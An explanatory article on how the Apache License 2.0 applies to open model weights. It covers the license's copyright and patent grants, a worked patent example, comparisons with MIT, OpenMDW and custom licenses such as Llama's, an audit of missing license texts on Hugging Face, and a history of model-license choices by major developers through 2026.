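# Apache 2.0 as a license for open model weights

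## What the Apache License 2.0 grants and requires

The Apache License 2.0 is a software license published in January 2004 by the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Apache web server. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the licensed work without paying a fee, on conditions that mostly concern notices. The foundation wrote it for program code, but AI developers now also apply it to the weights of models they offer for download.

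*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, defines model weights as "the numerical settings a model learns during training that shape how it responds". A separate program has to load the weights and do the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. This separation between weights and program matters when patents are involved.

In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2016) describes a license as permission to do something the owner could otherwise sue over, which makes it in effect a promise not to sue. Apache 2.0 is a public license, so anyone who obtains a copy has this permission without signing or asking. The permission has conditions, and the owner can sue anyone who ignores them, probably for copyright infringement.

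Sinclair's *Licence Profile* (2010), a peer-reviewed commentary on the Apache text, defines a permissive license as one with broad permissions and no "copyleft". Copyleft is a rule that anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the original license. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known license with this rule. Apache 2.0 has no such rule, so a company can build a product on the work and sell it on closed terms.

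### The definitions

The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) opens with definitions, and several of them decide how far the later clauses reach.

The "Work" is the work of authorship that the owner makes available under the license, "as indicated by a copyright notice" in or attached to it. Some lawyers doubt that model weights are a work of authorship. The Work can come in "Source" form, meaning "the preferred form for making modifications", or in "Object" form, meaning anything produced by mechanically transforming the source, such as compiled code. The licensor may release either form and does not have to supply the source.

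The license defines "Derivative Works" as works based on the licensed work whose changes, taken as a whole, amount to an original work of authorship. It excludes works that remain separable from the licensed work or merely link to its interfaces. Under this definition, an application that calls a model would probably not be a derivative work. A fine-tuned version, made by training the weights further on new data, is more likely to be one. The distinction matters less than it would under the GPL, because Apache 2.0 does not require derivative works to be licensed on the same terms.

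A "Contribution" is anything that a copyright owner intentionally submits for inclusion in the Work, unless the owner marks it "Not a Contribution". Section 5 puts Contributions under the Apache License by default. "Contributor" means the licensor plus everyone whose Contributions the licensor has incorporated. A released model may have only one Contributor, the company that trained it. The patent clause, which attaches to Contributions, still applies to such a model because the definition of "Contribution" includes "the original version of the Work".

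The licensee, which the license calls "You", can be a whole corporate group. The group includes the company acting under the license and every company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Owning half of a company's shares counts as control.

### The copyright grant

Under section 2, each Contributor gives the licensee a copyright license to reproduce the Work, prepare Derivative Works, display and perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. Sinclair notes that this list parallels the exclusive rights in section 106 of the US Copyright Act, which leaves less room for dispute than the older BSD license's "redistribution and use". So far as copyright covers model weights, the grant lets licensees copy them to any number of machines, fine-tune them and sell the result. The license has no list of forbidden uses and no cap on the number of users.

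The grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Perpetual means it has no expiry date, though it cannot outlast the underlying rights. Patents expire regardless of the license, and Google's *Patents in Open Source* sets the Apache text beside the Academic Free License, which grants its patent license "for the duration of the patents". Irrevocable means the licensor cannot take the permission back. A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its own page and put its next model under stricter terms, but people who already hold copies keep their rights and may go on supplying copies to others. The license's conditions still apply, because the grant is "subject to" them.

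### Conditions on redistribution

Section 4 has four conditions for anyone who passes on the Work or a derivative:

- Give recipients a copy of the license.
- Put prominent notices on modified files stating that you changed them.
- In the source form of a derivative, keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply.
- If the Work came with a text file named NOTICE, pass on the attributions in it.

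A distributor who meets these conditions may put different terms on the modifications or on the derivative as a whole. The conditions apply to copies given to other people, so a company that runs the weights on its own servers without distributing copies has, on a plain reading, no recipient to notify.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 Hugging Face models labeled Apache 2.0, MIT or BSD. It found that 95.8% lacked the full license text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications in the same audit. The researchers argue that these omissions can put reuse outside the license and under ordinary copyright, under which only the author has permission to reuse the model.

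That conclusion looks too strong for Apache 2.0. A redistributor must include a copy of the license but can download one, and must keep only the notices that exist. The license's appendix also provides a short notice that links to the full text. The lack of a copyright notice is a harder problem, because the definition of "Work" relies on one to identify what the owner has licensed. If a repository has only an "apache-2.0" tag, a user would have to argue that the tag shows what the owner intended to license.

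### Names, warranties and liability

Section 6 does not grant permission to use the licensor's trademarks, except for "reasonable and customary use in describing the origin of the Work" and for reproducing the NOTICE file. A company that fine-tunes a model can therefore state which model it started from, but it would need separate permission to sell the result under the original model's name.

Section 7 provides the Work "as is" and disclaims every warranty, including title and non-infringement. Mitchell explains that a warranty of non-infringement would be a promise that the goods do not infringe somebody else's intellectual property. Section 8 excludes liability for damages unless the law requires it or the contributor has agreed to it in writing. Section 9 lets a redistributor sell a warranty or an indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses), but only on its own behalf, and it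 must protect the other contributors from any resulting claims. A company that runs downloaded weights therefore carries its own legal risk. Cooley warns that such deployments may lack the indemnity that comes with many hosted AI services, but adds that firms that host open-weight models for customers may offer their own contractual protection.

### The patent grant

Someone with full copyright permission for a program can still infringe a patent by running it, because copyright covers how the program is written and a patent can cover what it does. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Infringement of patent*, a person infringes by making, using, offering to sell, selling or importing a patented invention without authority. Section 3 of the Apache License grants permission for the same acts with respect to the Work.

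Each Contributor grants a patent license that covers only certain claims, the numbered statements in a patent that define what its owner can forbid. The Contributor must be able to license the claim, and the claim must be "necessarily infringed" by the Contribution alone or by the combination of the Contribution with the Work to which the Contributor submitted it. Red Hat's counsel Jeffrey Kaufman (2018) explains in *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* that without the combination test, a company could contribute code that infringes nothing alone, wait for the project to absorb it, and then demand royalties on the combined work.

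The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF CLA FAQ* compares a contributor's patents with the work as it stood at the time of contribution. The grant therefore includes a patent the contributor acquires later if it already covered the original contribution, but not a patent that covers the project only because other people later extended it. The FAQ concerns the foundation's own projects, so another licensor could argue for a different reading, though Kaufman thinks that argument would probably fail.

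The word "necessarily" narrows the patent grant further. Version 3 of the GPL covers patent claims that would be infringed by "some manner" of making, using or selling the contributor's version. The Apache License arguably does not cover a claim that users can avoid infringing while still using the Work. Sinclair also reads the clause as excluding patents that only a modified version would infringe, so a person who changes the Work may need rights that the original contributors did not grant.

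The patent grant covers only patents that contributors have the right to license. If a rival of the developer owns a patent on a common part of language models, it can sue any user of the released weights, and the license gives the user no warranty against such a claim.

A licensee also loses its patent licenses for the Work if it starts patent litigation against "any entity" alleging that the Work or a Contribution in it infringes. The licenses end on the day of filing. A counterclaim has the same effect. Because "You" includes affiliates, a suit by one subsidiary would plausibly end the licenses for the whole group. Apache 2.0 gives no grace period, whereas version 1.1 of the Mozilla Public License allowed sixty days in some cases to resolve the dispute.

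If a licensee files a patent suit claiming that the licensed work infringes, section 3 ends only the licensee's patent licenses for that work. The copyright license survives because section 2 has no matching clause. Sinclair overstates the effect by writing that the Apache License "ceases" for such a litigant. A patent suit over some other product has no effect, and neither does a copyright suit over training data. By contrast, OpenMDW, a license that the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models, terminates a recipient's rights over either a patent or a copyright suit against the model materials, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026).

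### A worked example with three patents

Suppose a developer releases a language model's weights under Apache 2.0, without any code, and owns three US patents. One covers a training method. Another covers an attention mechanism, which computes how much each part of the input should affect the others when the model runs. The third covers a phone battery. The license text easily settles whether the license covers the battery patent, but not the other two. What follows about those two is inference from the license and the US patent statute.

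The grant plausibly covers the attention patent. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, notes that a system or method embodying a model's architecture may be patentable, so such a patent could exist. If the weights work only with this mechanism, nobody can use them without practicing the patent, and a license to "use" the Work that left the patent out would be of little use. The developer could reply, reading the license literally, that the Contribution is a file of numbers, that the infringement happens in software somebody else wrote, and that section 3 mentions combination with the Work but not with outside programs. But US law treats the sale of a component especially made for an infringing use as contributory infringement, which makes it easier to describe the file itself as infringing. The developer's reply would be much weaker if it had released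 its inference code under the same license.

Whether the patent grant applies depends largely on what the patent claims. If it claims only a faster way to compute attention, and a slower unpatented way gives the same answers, users do not "necessarily" infringe, so the grant probably does not cover the patent.

A user who only runs the finished weights does not perform the developer's patented training method. The patent statute also forbids using a product "made by" a patented process, but weights look more like information than a manufactured article, so the developer would struggle to apply that rule to them. If the developer succeeded, the released file would itself infringe, and the license's patent grant should then cover it. Running the weights therefore seems safe either way. A user who applies the patented method to train a new model or fine-tune this one probably has no license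 to do so, because the released weights can be used without that method.

The grant does not cover the battery patent, because running a language model does not infringe any claim to a battery. On the foundation's reading, later combining the model with other things does not extend the grant to more claims, so the patent stays outside the grant even if the model is installed on a phone that contains the battery.

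Some lawyers would say that much of this matters little in practice. In *Apple Releases an Almost Open Source AI Model* (2024), the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker doubts that a model can embody any patent rights, because current US law does not allow patents on inventions created automatically without human authorship. Her argument is reasonable for the learned weights but weaker for an attention mechanism that engineers designed. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) lists patent treatment among the things that may be unclear when a model is released under Apache 2.0, though the foundation was promoting its own alternative.

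### MIT and Apple's 2024 license

The MIT License, the other common permissive choice, is 171 words long and does not contain the word "patent". It gives permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", listing examples such as "use", "copy" and "sell", on condition that copies include the copyright notice and the license text. Mitchell concluded in 2016 that it is unclear whether this permission includes a patent license. In his *Deprecation Notice* (2019), he urged developers to stop using the license, partly because MIT and BSD terms "don't handle patents".

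Scott Peterson (2018), in *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?*, argues that the MIT License does grant patent rights. He observes that its grant contains neither the word "patent" nor the word "copyright", yet nobody worries that it gives only an implied copyright license. He relies on *De Forest Radio Telephone Co. v. United States*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision, which held that a patent owner grants a license through any language or conduct from which another person may properly infer consent. According to Google, the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, also holds that every open-source license implies a patent grant.

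Peterson's argument is stronger when the developer that released the work owns the patent. A company that invited the world to use its model "without restriction" would have a weak case against people who did. If he is right, MIT may even be the more generous license, since it has no "necessarily infringed" test and no termination clause. Apache 2.0 offers a written patent grant that a company's lawyers can rely on without first having to win that argument.

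Apple ruled out this argument in the license for OpenELM, a language model it released in 2024. The license, reproduced in *Early thoughts on "Apple sample code license"?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, grants rights only "under Apple's copyrights". It excludes all other rights, "express or implied", and specifically any patent rights that derivative works may infringe. The exclusion of implied rights matters most, because an MIT licensee would rely on those rights to defend itself. If the developer in the example had used Apple's wording, it could still have enforced its attention patent against users. A participant in the thread noted that the Initiative no longer approves licenses that withhold patents in this way. Meeker agreed that the terms fell short of open source, but thought it unlikely that Apple meant to sue anyone for using the model, and attributed the clause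 to cautious drafting.

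## Whether a license written for code fits model weights

A developer can include the Apache License with a file of weights, but the license's definitions describe things people write, such as source code and documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that licenses of this kind suit models badly. The argument for a poor fit has four premises: weights may have no human author, a model has no obvious "source", the boundaries of "derivative" are unclear, and the license does not clear rights in the training data. All four have some merit, but they weaken a permissive license far less than they weaken one with strict conditions.

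### Human authorship

Copyright requires a human author. The people who build a model choose its architecture, data and training settings, but an algorithm then sets the weights. Following Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Chae and colleagues think that copyright probably does not protect weights, though they note that no precedent has settled the question. Michael Dolan, who leads the Linux Foundation's legal programs, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point".

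If that is right, section 2 grants a copyright license to weights that nobody holds copyright in. A licensee who only wants to use, change and sell the weights loses nothing, because copying them never required copyright permission. The grant still applies to any inference code and documentation in the same release, because people wrote them.

The patent grant is more open to challenge. It covers patent claims that a "Contribution" infringes, and the license defines a Contribution as a "work of authorship". A developer with a patent on its model's attention mechanism could argue that weights are not a work of authorship, so releasing them granted no patent rights. A court would probably resist this argument, since the developer attached the license to the weights and users could fairly infer permission. But an Apache user would then be relying on implied permission, much as an MIT user does,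 and the written patent grant was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Weights may also be covered by rights that section 2 does not mention. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, lists database rights and trade secrets alongside copyright. Trade secrets are a minor concern. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's license-review list, calls a trade secret claim over openly published materials "close to a contradiction", because publication destroys the secrecy. Database rights exist in only some jurisdictions, and if a developer asserted one against its own licensees, they could probably raise the same implied-permission defense.

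A licensor who wants to enforce conditions has much more to lose if copyright doesn't cover the weights. US courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable through copyright, notably in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), as Jewitt and colleagues note. Without copyright, the licensor would have to sue for breach of contract and prove that the user agreed to the terms. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been skeptical of online terms that a site merely links to. An Apache licensor in this position loses the power to require a license copy and some notices, while a developer whose custom license caps the number of users could lose its main means of enforcing the cap.

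Apache 2.0 lets a company fine-tune weights and sell the result on closed terms. But if the new weights, like the originals, have no copyright, the company needs contracts or secrecy to stop customers from passing them on.

### What counts as source

Whether weights are "Source" or "Object" depends on which form people prefer for making changes. People who adapt a model usually start from its weights, which they fine-tune, merge with other weights, or quantize (store at lower precision). Of the 1,922,385 Hugging Face models in Jewitt and colleagues' initial collection, 29.6% had a declared base model and only 7.1% had a declared training dataset. These figures measure what people disclose, not what they prefer to work from, but they fit the view that weights are the source.

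Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that a strong case remains for treating training data as AI's equivalent of source code. Some changes to a model require that data. For example, a developer who wants to be sure a model never learned from certain documents has to train it again without them. On this view, training resembles compiling, and the weights are the object form. Programmers sometimes patch compiled programs directly, but that does not make the compiled file the source.

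Fine-tuning model weights is only partly like patching a compiled program. Programmers mostly patch a compiled program because they don't have the source code, but developers who have all of their training data still fine-tune existing weights to change a model's behavior. The weights are therefore the preferred form for many modifications, while the data and training code are preferred for others.

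Whether weights count as source or object form matters little under Apache 2.0, because the grant covers both forms and the licensor may release either. The distinction does affect one condition, which requires distributors to keep copyright and attribution notices in the source form of a derivative. If weights are object form, somebody who distributes only fine-tuned weights doesn't have to meet that condition but must still meet the other three in section 4. The GPL requires distributors to supply source code, so under that license the same question could decide whether they have to hand over training data.

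### Derivatives

Apache 2.0's definition of a derivative work, which requires original authorship and excludes separable works, is hard to apply to models. Chae and colleagues observe that terms such as "modification" and "linking" are fairly well defined for code, but people can build on a model in many more ways.

A fine-tuned model is based on the original weights, because fine-tuning starts from them and shifts them. But if numbers set by an algorithm are not authorship, the shifts are not authorship either, and the fine-tuned model falls outside the license's definition of a derivative work. Section 4 also covers copies of the Work itself "with or without modifications", so whoever distributes the fine-tuned model has to meet nearly the same conditions whether it counts as a derivative work or a modified copy. If the original weights have no copyright, the distributor needs no copyright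 license.

An adapter is a small file of additional weights that someone trains without changing the original model. A program combines the two when the model runs. An adapter distributed alone contains none of the original weights and fits well within Apache 2.0's exclusion for separable works, so its maker probably has no obligations to the original developer under the license. Merging the adapter into the base weights produces the equivalent of a fine-tuned model, and the license's conditions then apply.

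Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, ran automated license checks on 908,449 Hugging Face models and found no license information for 56.67% of adapter-based derivatives. If the base model is under Apache 2.0, the omission probably does not breach that license. It mainly hurts people who download the adapter, since they have no stated permission from the person who made it.

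A merged model combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Nobody can cleanly separate the parents afterwards, so every parent's conditions plausibly apply. Merging two Apache 2.0 models causes little difficulty, as long as both sets of notices are kept. If one parent has a restrictive custom license, its restrictions carry over even if the person who merged the models labels the result Apache 2.0. Han and colleagues found "license drift", a mismatch between a model's license and that of its ancestor, in 8.05% of fine-tuning links. Drift away from an Apache base can be legitimate, because Apache 2.0 allows different terms on derivatives. It is more worrying when a model with a restrictive license is relabeled Apache 2.0, since users may believe they have rights that were never validly granted.

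A distilled model learns from another model's outputs. If its developer trained it from scratch, it contains none of the other model's weights and is probably not a derivative under Apache 2.0, even though in ordinary speech it derives from that model. But not every model called "distilled" is trained from scratch. Chae and colleagues report that DeepSeek's distilled models carry both an MIT license and the license terms of the base models they started from.

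Plain outputs are the easiest case, because text that a model generates is not a modified version of its weights and Apache 2.0 has no clause that restricts it. The Linux Foundation still lists rights over outputs among the things the license leaves unclear, and an express clause about them would reassure cautious lawyers. But a developer that wanted to restrict outputs would first need a legal right over them, and Chae and colleagues doubt that AI-generated outputs have copyright either.

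Under Apache 2.0, the meaning of "derivative" therefore mostly determines who must pass on notices. Chae and colleagues consider the problem particularly serious for copyleft licenses.

### Rights in the training data

The Apache grant covers only rights that the contributors can license. If a developer trained a model on novels without permission, the novelists keep any claims they have. In the United States, those claims depend largely on fair use, a defense that courts decide case by case. Jewitt and colleagues contrast two 2025 rulings. The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected the defense where the product arguably competed with the training material, while Meta won partial summary judgment on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Cooley notes that such disputes generally involve developers rather than the companies that deploy their models.

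Users would face more risk if courts accepted the theory that weights store training data in compressed form, because copying the weights would also mean copying the works inside them. The developer might then have no copyright of its own in the weights, since they would contain thousands of other people's works. Datasets under a Creative Commons ShareAlike license raise a related problem, because new works built from them must carry the same license. According to Cooley, whether that rule applies to a trained model depends on the facts. If it does, the developer had no right to license the weights under Apache 2.0.

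Software has always had a version of this problem. A programmer who pastes somebody else's code into an Apache project without permission exposes users to infringement claims, because no license can grant rights that the licensor lacks. The problem is larger for models because they are trained on so many works by different owners, and users often cannot find out which works were used.

Fontana thinks the mismatch is modest. He told TechTarget that for the more permissive licenses, "it is fairly straightforward to map those license terms to the use of models". His view is the stronger one for ordinary use of the weights, because Apache 2.0 imposes so few conditions that doubts about its definitions rarely change what a user may do, with the patent grant as the main exception.

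### The Permissive-Washing audit

Even a suitable license can fail if developers do not publish it properly. Jewitt and colleagues tested this by tracing datasets into models and models into applications. They kept Hugging Face models with at least one "like", added those models' ancestors, and looked for models with a declared training dataset. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that load these models, and dropped programs with no stars. This left 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

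In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, the model and the application each had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. The researchers ran ScanCode, a license detector, on the likely license files and README pages. They counted a license text as present if at least 90% of it matched, and also looked for a copyright notice.

| Labeled as permissive | Total | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
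|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 36 | 30 | 23 |
| Models | 4,077 | 171 | 197 | 132 |
| Applications | 16,408 | 15,081 | 12,537 | 12,172 |

Prominent organizations did no better, with only 7 of 462 datasets and models from 15 of them including both the license text and a named copyright holder. Google's BERT base model, for example, had the Apache text but named no copyright holder. The sentence-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in the study depend on, had an Apache label without the text.

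The finding about missing texts seems reliable for these models. The researchers scanned every file in a sample of 364 model repositories and found that their quicker method had completely missed the license information in only 2.2% of them. But the results pool three licenses, so there is no separate rate for Apache 2.0, and they cover only models with a traceable dataset and application.

A second part of the audit is less convincing. The researchers started from the few datasets and models that had both items and checked whether the copyright notice reappeared downstream. It did in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model, and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application. They describe the missing notices as broken attribution obligations. But a program that only names a model and downloads it from Hugging Face when it runs does not redistribute the weights, so its author may not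 have to provide a notice under section 4. Training on a dataset does not necessarily redistribute it either.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the gap between models and applications comes partly from the websites that host them. GitHub users expect a LICENSE file in every project, while Hugging Face users usually enter the license as a tag on the model's description page. If so, license texts are missing more because of publishing habits than because of any flaw in Apache's wording, and a license written for AI would not fix the problem.

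### Two proposed repairs

OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) is a new permissive license that the Linux Foundation developed with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others and first released in 2025. Chae and colleagues instead edited the Apache text clause by clause. The table compares their redraft with Apache 2.0 and the current version of OpenMDW.

| | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 | Redraft by Chae and colleagues |
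|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A "Work" of authorship | Models, plus any data, code and documents supplied under the license | Models, including weights and code |
| Rights granted | Copyright and certain patent claims | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights | All intellectual property "or other rights", with Apache's patent clause |
| Outputs | No clause | No restrictions | Usable for training, under a naming rule and a use policy |
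| Others' rights in training data | No specific clause | User must deal with them | No warranty from the licensor |
| Events that end rights | Patent suit over the Work ends patent licenses | Patent or copyright suit over the materials ends all rights | Apache's patent rule, plus termination for breaching the use policy |

OpenMDW permits anyone to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", whether or not weights are a work of authorship. The grant also covers patent rights "included or embodied" in the materials. These expressly include a model's architecture, so the grant would cover a patent on the model's attention mechanism more clearly than Apache's would. Distributors must keep a copy of the license and any applicable notices, but Dolan notes that they need not state their changes or maintain a NOTICE file.

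OpenMDW does not define derivatives. Its conditions apply to anyone who distributes "any portion" of the materials, so people could still argue over whether a heavily fine-tuned model contains a portion of the original. It also does not clear rights to training data. Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose it over Apache 2.0. In a message that Dolan quoted on the review list, Fontana wrote that OpenMDW-1.1 works as a "plain old software license", partly because its drafters also meant it for software.

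NVIDIA is the most prominent user of OpenMDW. When the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May 2026, NVIDIA planned to adopt it for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families. By August, Dolan had counted 19 NVIDIA models under it. NVIDIA lists Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, but GR00T under the company's own license and Apache 2.0. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announced that another model family would switch, on the ground that software licenses can be ambiguous when applied to model files. Adoption is still small. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a census on the license's own website, found 48 groups of models and releases from 12 groups of publishers, whereas Chae and colleagues found Apache 2.0 on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models alone.

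The main dispute concerns copyright suits. Under version 1.0, users lost their rights only if they filed a patent suit, and version 1.1 added copyright suits. Dolan argues that copyright claims are the realistic threat to model developers, and that nobody should rely on a license to materials while asking a court to declare them unlawful. Users keep their rights if they are responding to an earlier suit against them or claim only that an output infringes.

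In the *For Approval* thread, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) objected with the example of a developer who includes an MIT-licensed package in a model release and violates the MIT terms. If the package's author also uses the model and sues, the author loses the right to use the model. Dolan accepts that result, but replies that the author keeps every legal remedy and that an exception for good-faith suits would be unworkable because every plaintiff would claim it. Losing the model this way is a real drawback that Apache 2.0 does not have.

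Moming Duan (2026), who studies model licensing, raises a concern in the same thread about cloud services that store customers' text for a model to retrieve. He thinks the stored text could count as part of the Model Materials, so a customer who sued over it would lose the license to the model. This reading seems strained, because the definition covers what the licensor provides to the user, and here the user provided the text. If weights have no copyright, a claimant who loses the license may also lose little beyond patent rights and rights in the accompanying files. Open Source For You reported in late August 2026 that the Open Source Initiative had not yet decided whether to approve the license.

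Chae and colleagues' redraft expressly covers derivatives made by fine-tuning, adaptation or merging, and drops the requirement that the changes amount to an original work of authorship. It also replaces the NOTICE file with a model card, the page that documents a model. The redraft still defines a Contribution as a "work of authorship", but it names the original model as an example.

Other changes make the license much less permissive. A developer who uses the model or its outputs to train and release another model must begin the new model's name with the original's. The name of a model trained using three such models would apparently have to begin with all three names, even though the redraft keeps Apache's clause withholding most trademark rights. Users must also follow Meta's Llama 4 use policy and indemnify the licensor against certain claims if they use the model where local law may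 restrict it.

These additions depend on the licensor's power to enforce conditions, which the doubt about authorship undermines. Chae and colleagues suggest having people acknowledge safety disclosures when they download a model. A similar step could help prove a contract with the person who downloaded the weights, but it would do little against somebody who received them from a third party and never saw the download page.

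## Which models use Apache 2.0, and the custom licenses others use

Developers keep writing conditions into model licenses, though courts may not enforce them. Most large developers have also used Apache 2.0, sometimes within days of releasing another model under stricter terms.

### Releases from 2023 to 2025

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023 under terms that allowed only noncommercial research. That May, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B. Businesses could use it but owed a 10% royalty on annual revenue from it above $1 million. Within days, the institute dropped the royalty and moved the model to Apache 2.0. But its much larger Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, had a custom license that did not include the right to sell the model as a hosted service.

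The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, and Mixtral 8x7B that December. In 2024 it released its coding model Codestral under a license that barred production use. Its license for Mistral Large 2 allowed only research use, and commercial users had to buy a separate one. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Small 3 in January 2025 and said it would also use that license for its general-purpose models.

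In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. A week later it released Devstral Small 2 under the same license, but put the larger Devstral 2, a coding model less than a fifth the size of Mistral Large 3, under a modified MIT license. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes the modification, which withholds all rights from any company with more than $20 million in revenue in the preceding month. The restriction also applies to derivatives, and the quoted text makes no exception for private use.

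Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in March 2024. It published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025 under a custom license that forbids using them to train other AI models, except for fine-tuned versions of Grok 2.

Alibaba's Qwen team began in 2023 with its own license, which required large services to ask for permission. It then moved most models to Apache 2.0, but Qwen (2024) put the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under a research license, even though several larger models in that family had Apache terms. Willison wrote that every Qwen model released in July 2025 was under Apache 2.0. A user later reported on Hugging Face that Qwen3-Coder-Next's Apache tag linked to a missing file (*license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*).

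OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

### The Llama license

Meta opened Llama to commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023, under a license it wrote and has revised with most later versions. The Llama 3.2 license, from September 2024, grants a "non-transferable and royalty-free limited license" to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Meta can end this license if the user breaches it, whereas Apache 2.0's grant is perpetual and irrevocable. Anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model agrees to be bound by Meta's terms, so Meta could argue breach of contract even if copyright turns out not to protect weights.

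The best-known condition applies to companies whose products, together with those of their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. These companies must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may refuse. A startup that passes 700 million users after the release keeps its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects almost no one except a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

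Anyone who distributes a Llama model, or a product or service containing one, must display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". The earlier Llama 2 license was stricter and prohibited using outputs to improve any other large language model.

Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as weapons development and fraud. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also stated that Meta grants no rights in its multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies with their main place of business there. They may still use products built on those models by others elsewhere. Llama 3.2 also had text-only versions that EU companies could use, but every Llama 4 model released in April 2025 was multimodal.

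That month, Willison thought the license was becoming a liability for Meta because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen had become real competitors. He wrote that it was "just limiting enough" that it could be the deciding factor for someone choosing a model.

### Gemma's switch

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024 under its own terms of use. Users had to avoid a list of prohibited uses and impose the same restrictions on anyone they passed the model to. Google reserved the right to restrict uses it believed broke the terms. Derivatives under the terms included models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, so the restrictions could apply to distilled models that contained none of Gemma's weights.

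Google announced on April 2, 2026 that Gemma 4 would be the first Gemma generation under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Earlier versions remain under their original terms. The change removed the use restrictions and the rule on distilled models, and gave users a written patent grant. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google kept its far stronger Gemini models closed.

### The split in 2026

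In the summer and fall of 2026, three companies released very large models under licenses with commercial conditions, and two of them also released much smaller models under Apache 2.0.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went first, releasing its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under an MIT license with an added rule that the largest commercial products had to display the model's name. It released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026, under a stricter license. The full text, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, requires a separate agreement from anyone who runs a "Model as a Service" business and has revenue above $20 million over any consecutive 12 months. Such a business gives third parties access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Building the model into particular features of a product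 does not count, nor does passing requests to a model hosted by someone else.

The revenue test covers everything the company and its affiliates earn, whether or not it comes from AI, so a retailer with billions in sales and one small model-hosting subsidiary would exceed it. The license then requires the agreement before "any commercial purpose", so the retailer would also need one to put Kimi K3 in a shopping assistant. A company doesn't need the agreement for internal use if nobody outside gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities, or for use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners.

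Alibaba followed two weeks later with a downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on August 12 and Qwen3.8-27B on August 14. Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max has a custom license with a threshold of $50 million over any 12 months, which applies to hosts and to sellers of "AI work assistants". DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while Qwen keeps image input for the version it hosts.

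Alibaba has also used custom terms below its top tier. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the Qwen Community License 1.0, which a user pasted into a discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page under the question "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" The license has no revenue threshold for hosts. Any company that runs a model-as-a-service business, or sells an assistant designed mainly for coding or office work, needs a separate license before using the model commercially. The clause protects Alibaba's own business, since the license lists its Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants.

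Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model Muse Glimmer on August 10. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its license as Apache 2.0, which lacks the user threshold, naming rule and use policy of the Llama licenses. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms". According to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a use policy, and companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate license to deploy the model. The conditions extend to derivatives and outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on text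 from Muse Spark Open. The license allows internal research and applications.

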